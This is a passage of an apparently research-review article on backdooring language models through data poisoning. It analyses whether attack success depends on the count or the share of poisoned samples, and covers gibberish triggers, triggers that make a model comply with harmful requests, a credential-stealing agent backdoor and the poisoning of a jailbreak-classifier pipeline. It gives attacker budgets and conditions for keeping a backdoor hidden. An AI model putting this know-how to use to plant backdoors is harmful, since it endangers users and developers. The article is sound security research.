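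For general damage, it makes sense to state the budget as a share of the training data, and an attacker with a fixed number of documents becomes less dangerous as training sets grow. This reasoning doesn't automatically apply to backdoors. Perplexity on ordinary text is averaged over inputs that almost never contain the trigger, so it can stay normal even when the backdoor works perfectly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

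### Samples, tokens, classes and submissions

Researchers also have to choose a unit, whether they report a share or a count. An image sample is usually one picture of a standard size, but documents vary enormously in length. Suppose an attacker inserts 1,000 documents into a corpus of a million that average 1,000 tokens each. The poisoned share is 0.1% in documents. In tokens, it is 0.01% if the poisoned documents have 100 tokens each and about 1% if they have 10,000. The dictionary attack on the spam filter exploited this difference by putting most of the words in 2% of the messages.

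Halder and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the budget in tokens. They insert whole sequences until the next one would exceed the limit, so the actual share can differ slightly from the planned one. Tokens suit their question because the loss is an average over tokens. A document count may be more informative about an attacker who must publish each page separately.

The poisoned share can also be measured within one class instead of across the whole training set. In the standard CIFAR-10 test that Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed, the attacker poisons 25 of 2,500 images, or 1%. But all 25 come from one class of 250 images, so the attacker controls 10% of that class.

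They checked whether this was realistic by searching Google Images for the name of each CIFAR-10 class and counting how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of them. By that measure, 10% of a class is a large but possible budget for one website. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 10% of one class is about 0.01% of the dataset. A budget that looks negligible for the whole dataset can therefore be large within one class, or within one concept in a collection of text.

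Finally, a single submission from an attacker may produce several training samples. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that keeps a safety classifier up to date with new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. When the system finds a new jailbreak, a language model writes several variations of it, and the developer trains the classifier on those. The attacker submits a jailbreak with hidden instructions that make the language model write poisoned samples instead.

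The training set had 6,000 samples, half generated from jailbreaks and half harmless queries. Each submitted jailbreak produced an average of about three samples, so 18 submissions were enough for about 54 poisoned samples. That is roughly 1% of the training set, or roughly 2% of the samples labelled unsafe. Huang and colleagues describe their poison shares as upper limits because the language model does not always follow the hidden instructions.

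The number of submissions measures this attacker's effort most directly. If the developer generated ten variations of every jailbreak instead of three, and added harmless queries to keep the two halves equal, the same 18 submissions would produce about 180 poisoned samples. The poison count would more than triple with no extra work by the attacker, while the poisoned share would stay at about 1%.

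## Does the number or the share of poisoned samples decide whether a backdoor is learned?

A fixed number of poisoned samples does less general damage as the amount of clean data grows. Researchers can test whether the same is true of backdoors by holding the poison count m fixed, varying the clean count n, and measuring how often the trigger works.

Suppose 250 poisoned documents are just enough to plant a backdoor in a model that trains on a million clean ones. If success depends on the poison share, the attacker needs 2,500 documents against ten million clean ones, and 25,000 against 100 million. If it depends on the poison count, 250 are always enough. The truth could also lie in between. If m* is the smallest count that works, a simple way to cover all these cases is

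m* ∝ nᵇ,

where b is 1 if only the share matters and 0 if only the count does. With b = 0.5, a hundred times as much clean data would require ten times as many poisoned samples.

An experiment on a single training set can't measure b, because adding poison raises the count and the share together. Results are also hard to interpret if the model grows along with the data, since a larger model may need fewer examples to learn the backdoor, which would hide the effect of dilution.

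### Early results stated as counts

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, considered an insider on the team that collects photographs for a face recognition system. The insider could add a few dozen pictures unnoticed, but not the 20% of the training set that some earlier attacks assumed. In a training set of about 600,000 samples, five poisoned ones were enough to make the system mistake images similar to one chosen picture for another person. A trigger pattern that worked on many different images took about 50 poisoned samples, or 0.008% of the data, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Because the experiments used only one training set, they can't show whether an attacker would need 50 samples or 0.008% of the data in a set of a different size.

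In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked models like CLIP, which train on captioned images from the web and learn to give an image and its caption similar internal representations. Their backdoor reached 50% success with 300 poisoned images out of 3 million. They compared dataset sizes only for a targeted attack, which succeeded 40% of the time with 3 poisoned images out of 3 million and 20% of the time with 15 out of 15 million.

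Carlini and Terzis concluded that the larger dataset was not much harder to poison, but they had used 15 poisoned images on it and only three on the smaller one. The attack should have succeeded more often on the larger dataset if only the count mattered, and equally often on both if only the share mattered. Each success rate comes from 32 models, so the gap between them could be due to chance, and the two datasets also contain different pictures. This early comparison therefore does not support the idea that a fixed count is enough.

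In 2023, Wan and colleagues found that 100 poisoned fine-tuning samples could make a language model treat a chosen phrase as negative. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues point out that neither this study nor similar ones varied the mixture of clean and poisoned data. They tested directly whether the number or the share of poisoned samples matters.

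### Pretraining with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents

Earlier work on pretraining assumed the attacker could poison a percentage of the training data, for example 0.1% of all tokens. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. They asked whether an attacker needs that many documents.

They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. This Chinchilla-optimal ratio gives roughly the best model for a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount of data. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. They repeated each setup with three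 random seeds, for 72 runs in total.

The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it the openings of 300 texts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote. Random text has a very high perplexity. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the output was visibly garbled. The increase in perplexity shows how garbled the output is on average, so it isn't an attack success rate.

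All the models learned the backdoor from 250 documents. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, published charts of how the runs developed. These are the approximate results for 250 documents and the standard amount of data:

| Model | Training tokens | Poison share (tokens) | Training completed when gibberish appeared | Final increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 240 |
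| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 45% | 410–520 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 400–500 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 400–500 |

The smallest model had the highest share of poisoned samples, about 22 times that of the largest, but it learned the backdoor last and least thoroughly. If the share decided the outcome, the smallest model should have been the easiest to poison.

With 500 poisoned documents, the four models behaved almost identically. Each began producing gibberish about a quarter of the way through training, after seeing roughly 125 of the poisoned documents, and the final increases in perplexity were all between 355 and 460. With 100 poisoned documents, no model learned the backdoor.

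The number needed is more certain than the unit, which could be documents or tokens. All the poisoned documents followed the same recipe, so these runs can't show whether an attacker needs 250 documents or about 420,000 poisoned tokens. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could get a single web page into the training data could make that page longer.

### Separating dilution from model size

The 13B model trained on about 22 times as much clean data as the 600M model, but it also had about 22 times as many parameters. The extra clean data might weaken the backdoor while the extra parameters strengthen it, and the two effects might roughly cancel.

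There is good evidence for the second effect, that larger models can learn more from the same poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, so neither the count nor the share varied. Their backdoor made an AI agent run an attacker's command when a certain kind of file path appeared in a user's request. After further training on clean data to turn the models into agents, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion.

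Among the 72 pretraining runs, only those with half and double the data isolate dilution, because they change the amount of clean data without changing the model. They allow a direct test of the share:

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poison share (tokens) | Learned the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 6 billion | 100 | 0.0028% | No |
| 600M | 24 billion | 250 | 0.0018% | Yes |
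| 2B | 20 billion | 100 | 0.0008% | No |
| 2B | 80 billion | 250 | 0.0005% | Yes |

At both sizes, the attack failed at the higher share and succeeded at the lower one, which a rule based on the share alone can't explain.

The runs rule out growth in proportion to clean data, but they do not rule out a smaller effect. The 600M model began to write gibberish after seeing about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. For the 2B model, the range was about 100 to 200. If b were 1, the fourfold increase in data would have quadrupled the number needed, which the charts do not show. But if b were 0.2, the number would have risen by only 32%, which is easy to miss in ranges this wide. With that exponent, an attacker facing a thousandfold increase in clean data would need four times as many poisoned documents.

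Souly and colleagues call the number of poisoned samples needed to teach a backdoor "near-constant", but acknowledge that larger models may be more susceptible and that clean data slightly weaken the attack. Anthropic says nobody knows whether the pattern continues in models with more than 13 billion parameters or holds for more harmful behaviours.

### Switching languages partway through training

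In a set of experiments that used less compute, Souly and colleagues kept the model the same and varied the mixture much more. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter version from halfway through its pretraining and continued training it with poisoned data. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. In each poisoned sample, they inserted the trigger into an English text and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

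The Pythia runs continued training for 300 steps with poison shares from 0.1% to 5%. At 0.1%, the model trained on about 1,000 clean sequences for every poisoned one, and at 5% it trained on 19. For a given number of poisoned sequences, the success rate was about the same at every share. The shares covered a fiftyfold range, while the amount of clean data in the runs from scratch covered a fourfold range. However, every Pythia run started from the same half-trained model, so the total amount of clean data hardly differed. The runs differed in how much clean data came between one poisoned sample and the next.

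Another test varied the amount of clean data that came before the poison. The researchers took copies of the model that had trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, then trained each on fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters). The attack had a high success rate on all three after four batches, so four times as much earlier clean training did not make the model noticeably harder to poison.

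Four batches contain 4,096 sequences, however, which is much more poison than 250 documents. In the mixed runs too, the model needed more poisoned samples when many of them shared a batch. The model updates its parameters only once per batch, and Souly and colleagues suggest that it needs a certain number of updates that include poison to learn the backdoor. Real attackers would rarely have many samples in the same batch, so this effect makes little difference to them.

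### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 samples

In fine-tuning, researchers can vary the amount of clean data over a wider range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model from Meta, on sets of 1,000 to 100,000 samples. The backdoor trigger made the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Each run made one pass through the data, with the poisoned samples scattered at random, and the researchers took the median of five runs. For a given number of poisoned samples, the backdoor's success rate was nearly the same at every set size. The models still refused harmful requests that came without the trigger.

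They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's fine-tuning service. This model needed more poisoned samples than Llama did before it answered harmful requests. They could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method. Again, the amount of clean data made little difference.

In a third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo learned to answer in German after the trigger. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. Fifty poisoned samples make up 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest. Most of the runs with 100,000 samples used only one seed because of the cost, so a small effect of dataset size could have gone unnoticed.

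The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 samples in total, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value. An attacker who knew the size of the dataset but not the learning rate could still misjudge the required number by a factor of four or five.

### How much poison does extra clean data cost the attacker?

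To describe the Llama results with a formula, Souly and colleagues used symbolic regression, in which a computer searches through many possible equations for a simple one that fits the data. It found

success = 0.86 · N^(−0.86ᵐ),

where N is the size of the whole fine-tuning set and m is the poison count. With no poison, the exponent is −1 and success is 0.86/N, which is practically zero. As m grows, 0.86ᵐ shrinks towards zero, so the power of N approaches 1 and success approaches 86%.

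Solving for the number of poisoned samples that gives a success rate s leads to

m = ln[ln N / ln(0.86/s)] / ln(1/0.86).

The size of the dataset enters only through the logarithm of its logarithm, which grows extremely slowly:

| Size of fine-tuning set | Poisoned samples for 50% success | Poisoned samples for 80% success | Poison share at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9 | 30.2 | 3.0% |
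| 10,000 | 18.8 | 32.1 | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | 20.3 | 33.6 | 0.034% |

When the training set grows from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, the attacker needs about 3.4 more poisoned samples, whatever the target success rate, because ln N grows by a factor of 5/3 and ln(5/3)/ln(1/0.86) is about 3.4. If the share had to stay at 3%, the attacker would need about 3,000 poisoned samples in the largest set instead of 34.

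Souly and colleagues warn against relying on the formula's exact form. Many equations give similar values over the range they tested but may differ outside it, and leaving out a few data points or allowing different mathematical operations can produce a different formula. The formula also conflicts with one of their results. Its maximum is 86% success, but a model trained on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

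The equation for GPT-3.5-turbo's switch to German, (2/N)^(0.9ᵐ), has a similar problem. Taken literally, it gives 80% success at about 32 poisoned samples for the smallest set and 37 for the largest, but it took 50 to 90 in the experiments. Rounding may explain much of the difference, since replacing 0.9 with 0.95 raises the 32 to about 65. For Pythia, the search produced 0.0047^(0.37ᵐ), which does not contain N. It gives 90% success at m = 4, so m must count batches of poison here, not single samples.

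In all the fits, the number of poisoned samples needed grows very slowly, if at all, with dataset size. The fits summarize the measurements between 1,000 and 100,000 samples well, but they are a poor basis for predicting what happens with a billion.

### Which clean data grew?

In the harmful-request experiments, most of the clean data consisted of harmless instructions with ordinary answers. The rest consisted of harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. Souly and colleagues always included exactly as many of these refusals as poisoned samples, so a set of 100,000 samples with 50 poisoned ones had 50 refusals and 99,900 harmless samples.

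The experiment therefore diluted the poison only with harmless instructions, never with extra refusals. In the spam filter example, 90,000 extra emails similarly did not protect a competitor's name if none of them mentioned it. A developer with a larger safety dataset would probably also have more refusals, and these runs don't show whether that would change the number of poisoned samples needed. Raising the poison count also added refusals, which may have helped the model learn that the trigger determined whether to refuse.

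*The 'Sure' Trap* found a threshold of about 50 poisoned samples at every dataset size, and its experiments also included one refusal for every poisoned sample. They therefore confirm that harmless data has little effect but leave the same gap.

The experiment on switching to German doesn't have this weakness, because all its clean samples were questions with English answers, which trained the model on what to do when the trigger was absent. When the number of clean samples grew a hundredfold, the attacker still needed between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. For this simple backdoor, at least, adding many relevant clean examples did not dilute the poison much.

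### A higher threshold for an AI agent

In September 2026, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues independently tested a more complicated behaviour in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to act as an agent that carries out software tasks by running commands. Once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, the model also ran a command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker, and its reply never mentioned this. The attacker here trains and publishes the model, and so controls all the training data.

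The training conversations came in two versions. The clean version had an earlier date, and the poisoned version had the trigger year and the extra command. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number of each separately over 161 runs, from 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and from 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of requests with the trigger.

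No model trained on fewer than 750 poisoned conversations learned the backdoor, even when those conversations made up almost half of the data. Models commonly learned it when there were about 1,000 or more.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a fixed share. With 3,181 clean conversations, 1,000 poisoned ones are 24% of the set. If the share decided the outcome, about 250 poisoned conversations should have been enough alongside 795 clean ones, but nothing below 750 worked.

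Pallakonda and colleagues also grouped the runs by poison share and found "no steady trend at all", which overstates the case. The backdoor was installed in none of the 18 runs with a share below 15%, in 22 of 48 between 25% and 35%, and in 17 of 20 between 55% and 65%. The rate dipped only between 35% and 45%, to 6 of 17, and a dip that small could easily be chance. The overall rise doesn't prove that the share matters, though, because runs with a higher share also tend to have more poisoned conversations.

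Training length is a more serious complication. Every run went through its data twice, so smaller sets gave the model fewer training steps. A set of 250 poisoned and 795 clean conversations gives about 65 steps, while a set of 1,000 poisoned and 3,181 clean gives about 260. Some small sets may have failed because training was too short, which would make the number of poisoned samples look more important than it is. The amount of clean data also varied only fourfold, so the sweep can't rule out a weak effect of dilution any better than the pretraining runs can.

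The threshold was not sharp either. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean conversations, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their training losses were almost the same, so a developer could not have told from the loss which models had learned the backdoor.

The amount of clean data did clearly affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor ran the malicious command on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. With just 795 clean conversations, the typical backdoored model ran the command on 94% of requests without the trigger, so its owner would soon notice. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned data to teach the behaviour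 and enough clean data to confine it to the trigger.

### The number needed depends on the backdoor

Even if the amount of clean data hardly affects the number of poisoned samples needed, that number varies widely between backdoors. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the attack success rate reached about 50% with 19 poisoned samples and exceeded 90% with 23. The victim used LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. The 23 samples made up 4.2% of a set of about 550, and we can't tell from these figures alone whether the count or the share mattered. Pallakonda and colleagues also used LoRA, but their backdoor took at least 30 times as many poisoned samples, so LoRA can't fully explain why 23 were enough.

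One possible reason is that the agent had to tell the trigger year from several others in its training data, which is probably harder than noticing a strange phrase. The extra command was also more specific than a burst of gibberish. Pallakonda and colleagues tested only one trigger and one command, so they can't say how much each contributed.

The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on what counts as success. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Llama models past the threshold answered "Sure" to almost every harmful request containing the trigger, but followed it with harmful content only 60% to 80% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to say "Sure" from about 50 samples, but it stopped there and gave no harmful content. When the researchers replaced all the harmful prompts in the training data with harmless ones, it took about 150 samples to teach the one-word reply reliably. The smaller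 Llama model then gave harmful answers to only about 20% of unsafe requests containing the trigger.

Behaviours that must survive further training can require far more poison. Hu and colleagues also tested their agent backdoor with a rare string of characters as the trigger, using the 4B model and smaller amounts of poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish in a 13B model, the finished agent ran the attacker's command on 1.4% of prompts. About 50,000 documents gave 0.8%, and about 500,000 gave 20%. Each figure comes from a single run, which probably explains why the smallest amount gave a higher rate than the middle one. All these runs used 100 billion tokens of training data, so they don't test dilution. They do show that 250 documents is not a general estimate of what an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues found that figure for one simple behaviour,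 measured straight after pretraining.

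## Why can a fixed number be enough?

A backdoor resists dilution if the clean data do nothing to undo it. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a gibberish trigger that almost never appears in web text, so billions of extra clean tokens taught the model almost nothing about it. A small mathematical model makes this argument precise, though it is only an illustration, since no single weight in a real neural network corresponds to a single phrase.

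### A weight that only the poison moves

Suppose a model gives each feature of its input a weight and adds them up. The trigger has its own weight, w, which starts at zero. The model learns by stochastic gradient descent: it goes through the data in batches of B samples, averages the gradient over each batch, and moves the weights by the learning rate η times that average. Samples without the trigger have no effect on w. If each poisoned sample pushes w upwards with a gradient of size g, it raises w by ηg/B, and m of them raise it by

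mηg/B.

The total increase in w over one pass through the data, mηg/B, does not depend on the number of clean samples. Starting from the poison share ε gives the same result. An average batch contains εB poisoned samples, so an average step raises w by ηεg. One pass takes N/B steps, so the total increase is ηεg × N/B, which equals mηg/B because εN = m. If m stays fixed and the dataset becomes ten times as large, an average step raises w by a tenth as much, but there are ten times as many steps.

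Let η = 0.5, B = 50 and g = 1, and suppose the backdoor works once w reaches 2. Each poisoned sample adds 0.01 to w, so the attacker needs 200 of them. In a training set of 100,000 samples, those 200 are 0.2% of the data, and they raise w to 2 over 2,000 steps, an average of 0.001 per step. In a set of ten million, they are 0.002% of the data, and they still raise w to 2, but over 200,000 steps, an average of 0.00001 per step.

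In practice g shrinks during training, because a poisoned sample changes w less once the model gives the attacker's answer a high probability. This slows the growth of w, but that growth still doesn't depend on the number of clean samples, as long as g depends only on how much poison the model has already seen. General damage is different because clean and poisoned samples change the same weights, and each poisoned sample can offset only a limited number of clean ones.

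Once w outweighs everything else in the input, raising it further changes nothing. This may be why Pallakonda and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned their agent backdoor, but not how strong the backdoor was once learned.

### How weight decay brings the share back

Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction δ at each step. Clean batches now matter, because they shrink w without pushing it back up. On average, each step changes w to

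(1 − δ)w + ηεg,

and after t steps w is approximately

(ηεg/δ)(1 − e^(−δt)).

If training lasts far fewer than 1/δ steps, little decay has happened and w is close to mηg/B, so it depends on the number of poisoned examples, m. If training lasts far more than 1/δ steps, the push and the shrinkage balance and w settles near ηεg/δ, so it depends on the poisoned share, ε.

With δ = 0.00005, the changeover comes at around 20,000 steps:

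| Training samples | Steps | w with 200 poisoned samples | Poisoned samples needed for w = 2 | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 1.90 | 210 | 0.21% |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 1.26 | 316 | 0.032% |
| 10 million | 200,000 | 0.20 | 2,000 | 0.02% |
| 100 million | 2 million | 0.02 | 20,000 | 0.02% |

The attacker needs only 50% more poisoned samples for the first tenfold increase in data, but the last tenfold increase multiplies the number needed by ten. Even then, the number that matters is how many poisoned samples the model has seen in the last 1/δ steps.

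Real training has a counterpart to 1/δ. At each step, AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate η times a decay setting λ, so δ = ηλ. *Power Lines* (2025) describes 1/(ηλ) as the number of steps over which AdamW averages its updates. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), λ is typically 0.1 for large language models, so a learning rate of 0.0003 would make 1/δ about 33,000 steps. A run as long as Pythia's pretraining, 143,000 steps, would be more than four times that length. However, the learning rate usually falls during training, which lengthens the averaging period.

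This seems to put large models in the range where an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned samples rather than their count, but developers may also change λ as their datasets grow. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, proposed keeping the averaging period at a constant fraction of the run. With K times as much data, a developer would divide λ by K. If the run is always five times as long as 1/δ, the final weight is about a fifth of mηg/B whatever the size of the dataset. The attacker needs five times as many poisoned samples as without decay, but that number no longer grows with the clean data. If the developer instead leaves λ at 0.1 while adding data, the number does grow. In the small model, whether the count or the share matters therefore depends on how the developer sets λ, which threat models hardly ever mention.

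### How strong must the trigger be?

Two theories published in 2026 consider how conspicuous a trigger has to be. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, study two classes of data points, each scattered around its own centre in a bell curve. The attacker takes a share π of one class, shifts those points a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the other class's label. The shift is the trigger. (If the classes are equally large, π is twice the poison share ε.)

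The victim is a single artificial neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

which training fits by least squares. Without the squared term, this is a linear classifier. The squared term gives it one feature, u·x, and feature learning means that u turns towards the trigger.

In the linear case, the poison tilts the classifier in the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to πα. The attacker's later input is also shifted by α, so the effect on the output is proportional to πα². With feature learning, the poison makes β proportional to πα², and the neuron multiplies β by the square of the input's shift, which gives πα⁴. To keep the effect constant as π falls, the attacker needs

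α ∝ π^(−1/2) without feature learning, and α ∝ π^(−1/4) with it.

If the share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger has to be 100 times stronger in the first case but only 10 times stronger in the second.

Suppose the attacker wants a 90% success rate and each class centre is 1.5 standard deviations from the midpoint between the classes, so a clean model is right 93% of the time. At π = 1%, the formulas give a shift of about 25 standard deviations for the linear model and 6 with feature learning. At π = 0.0001%, the shifts are about 2,500 and 60. Accuracy on clean data changes only in proportion to π², so the owner would not notice a small attack in either case.

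Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism behind the near-constant number of poisoned documents, but it does not fully explain that result. They solve the model at its exact optimum for unlimited data, where the outcome depends on the share of poisoned documents and not on their number. If the attacker can't make the trigger stronger, the required share is fixed, so the required number grows in proportion to the clean data. The language-model experiments used the same trigger at every dataset size. The theory does show that a small poisoned share hinders an attacker much less than a linear analysis suggests.

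It also rests on strong assumptions. The noise follows a bell curve with the same shape in both classes, the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, and u points in the direction that overlaps most with the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained u as well, its overlap with the trigger was between 64% and 95% of the maximum. The two exponents fitted their test results well, but the tests used poison shares from 1% to 36% of one class, thousands of times higher than in pretraining. On handwritten digits, with 1% of a class poisoned and α = 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without. But the feature-learning model was also more accurate on clean digits, at 97% compared with 85%, which the theory doesn't predict, so something other than the trigger may account for part of the gap in attack success.

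### When a stronger trigger weakens the attack

Seddik and Seddik's attacker uses the same trigger strength in training and when the model is used. Often that isn't possible, for instance if the trigger is a sticker on a road sign whose size is limited. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes the strength at the time of use and varies only the strength in training. The success rate rises with training strength up to a peak, then falls.

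A model can fit a very strong trigger with a very small weight. Suppose weight × strength must equal 1 for the model to give the poisoned samples the attacker's label. If the training trigger has strength 1, the weight must be 1, and a trigger of strength 0.5 used after training contributes 0.5. If the training trigger has strength 10, a weight of 0.1 is enough, and the same later trigger contributes only 0.05.

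For least-squares training, the trigger's weight follows the formula

Aα/(B + Cα²),

which peaks at α = √(B/C). Here B no longer means the batch size. A and C are roughly proportional to the poison share when it is small, and B doesn't depend on it. So when the share falls by a factor of 100, the best training trigger becomes ten times stronger, but the weight it produces is still only a tenth of what it was. An attacker who can't strengthen the trigger at the time of use can't fully compensate for a smaller share.

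This theory covers linear models with a penalty on large weights, trained on Gaussian data, where the number of features grows in proportion to the number of samples. But Flynn and colleagues also found the peak in ResNet-18, an ordinary image network, when they poisoned 5% of a training set drawn from two CIFAR-10 classes.

They proved, for least squares, that the best trigger lies in the direction in which the clean data vary least. Seddik and Seddik's formulas imply the same, although they describe it the other way round. In the extreme case, the trigger never occurs in clean data, so the clean data don't vary in its direction at all and only the penalty λ limits the weight. When the share is small, Flynn and colleagues' formula makes the weight proportional to ε/λ. This matches the long-run weight in the small model, ηεg/δ, when δ = ηλ. Both results describe training that has run to its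 end, which is when the share matters, whereas the language models stopped after one pass through the data.

### Learning rate, batches and optimisers

If the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned samples, m, the formula mηg/B suggests that the learning rate, η, determines whether that number is 20 or 2,000. Halving η should double the m required.

The formula predicts that an attacker who needed 20 poisoned samples will need 320 if the learning rate falls to a sixteenth of its original value. When Souly and colleagues made that change on GPT-3.5-turbo, the number rose only to 90, so real models don't follow this simple formula.

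If the learning rate changes during training, some samples also influence the model more than others. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama at a constant rate, 100 poisoned samples at the very end of the data planted the backdoor effectively. When the rate fell steadily towards zero, poison at the end had little effect. Two attackers with the same number of poisoned samples can therefore differ greatly in success, depending on when the model trains on them.

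In the Pythia runs, poisoned samples were less effective when many of them shared a batch. This contradicts the small model's implication that they have the same total effect whether they arrive in one batch or in many. The attack seemed to require a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data, and it mattered little whether every batch contained poison or only every fifth one. Dense batches may have been less effective because optimisers such as Adam limit how far a weight can move in one step, however many samples in the batch push it in the same direction. The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, though, because four steps were enough when the batches consisted entirely of poison.

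The choice of optimiser probably matters too. Adam scales each weight's update by the size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight that rarely receives a gradient moves further when it does than it would under plain gradient descent. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) compared three optimisers on questions about facts that appeared in training with very different frequencies. Plain gradient descent struggled with the rare facts, Adam did better, and Muon, a newer optimiser, did much better than Adam. If the same holds for triggers, a developer who switches to Muon to learn rare facts would also make rare poison more effective.

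### More complicated triggers need more examples

A trigger can be any rule that separates the inputs that should set off the backdoor from those that shouldn't, not just a fixed phrase. The model sees examples of both and has to apply the rule to new inputs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that planting such a rule through the labels of poisoned data is the same problem as learning it from labelled examples.

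Learning theory has long had estimates of how many examples it takes to learn a rule. In the worst case, the number grows roughly as d/e, where e is the permitted error and d, the VC dimension, measures how varied the possible rules are. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The estimate doesn't depend on the amount of unrelated data, which is another reason to expect a poisoner to need a fixed number of examples rather than a fixed share of the data. However, the estimate describes an ideal learner, and a neural network may lose some of what it has learned while it trains on other data.

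Kaneko gave four language models lists of 16 numbers. Under the simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was in the upper half of the range. The table shows how accurately the backdoored models separated new triggers from other lists, with 50% equivalent to guessing:

| Poisoned triggers | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 50% | 49% | 52% |
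| 100 | 58% | 55% | 53% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 74% | 68% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 89% | 86% | 94% |

The other rule multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret weight, added the products, and tested the remainder after division by 1,024. No model learned this rule, and accuracy stayed between 48% and 52% even with 10,000 triggers. The models had memorised many of the examples, since they correctly classified 82% to 87% of the lists they had trained on. No realistic number of samples is enough for a backdoor like this.

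Between these extremes, Kaneko tested triggers made of one to ten strings that all had to be present. The number of samples needed grew with the number of strings. Subtler triggers from earlier attacks were still imperfect with 10,000 examples. One based on sentence structure worked 84% of the time and set off the backdoor on 12% of inputs without the trigger. For one based on writing style, the figures were 76% and 18%.

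These experiments show how much harder complexity makes the attack, but they do not show the effect of dilution. In the number-list tests, Kaneko mixed in nine parts of general instruction data for every part of number lists, so the clean data grew along with the poison.

### How often must a model see a text to memorise it?

The simplest backdoors resemble memorisation, since the model has to store an unusual response after seeing it a few times. Studies consistently find that repetition increases memorisation and that larger models need fewer repetitions, as *FictionalQA* (2025) notes in its literature review.

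Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, measured the number of repetitions directly. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on 100,000 random 100-digit sequences of zeros and ones. The k-th most common sequence appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/k, so some sequences came up far more often than others. A sequence counted as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its digits correctly.

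The rare sequences needed fewer presentations than common ones, even though more other data came between one appearance and the next. In 12-layer models, the number of presentations fell as k^(−0.7), so a sequence ten times rarer needed about a fifth as many. The rare sequences appeared later in training, when the models had become better at memorising.

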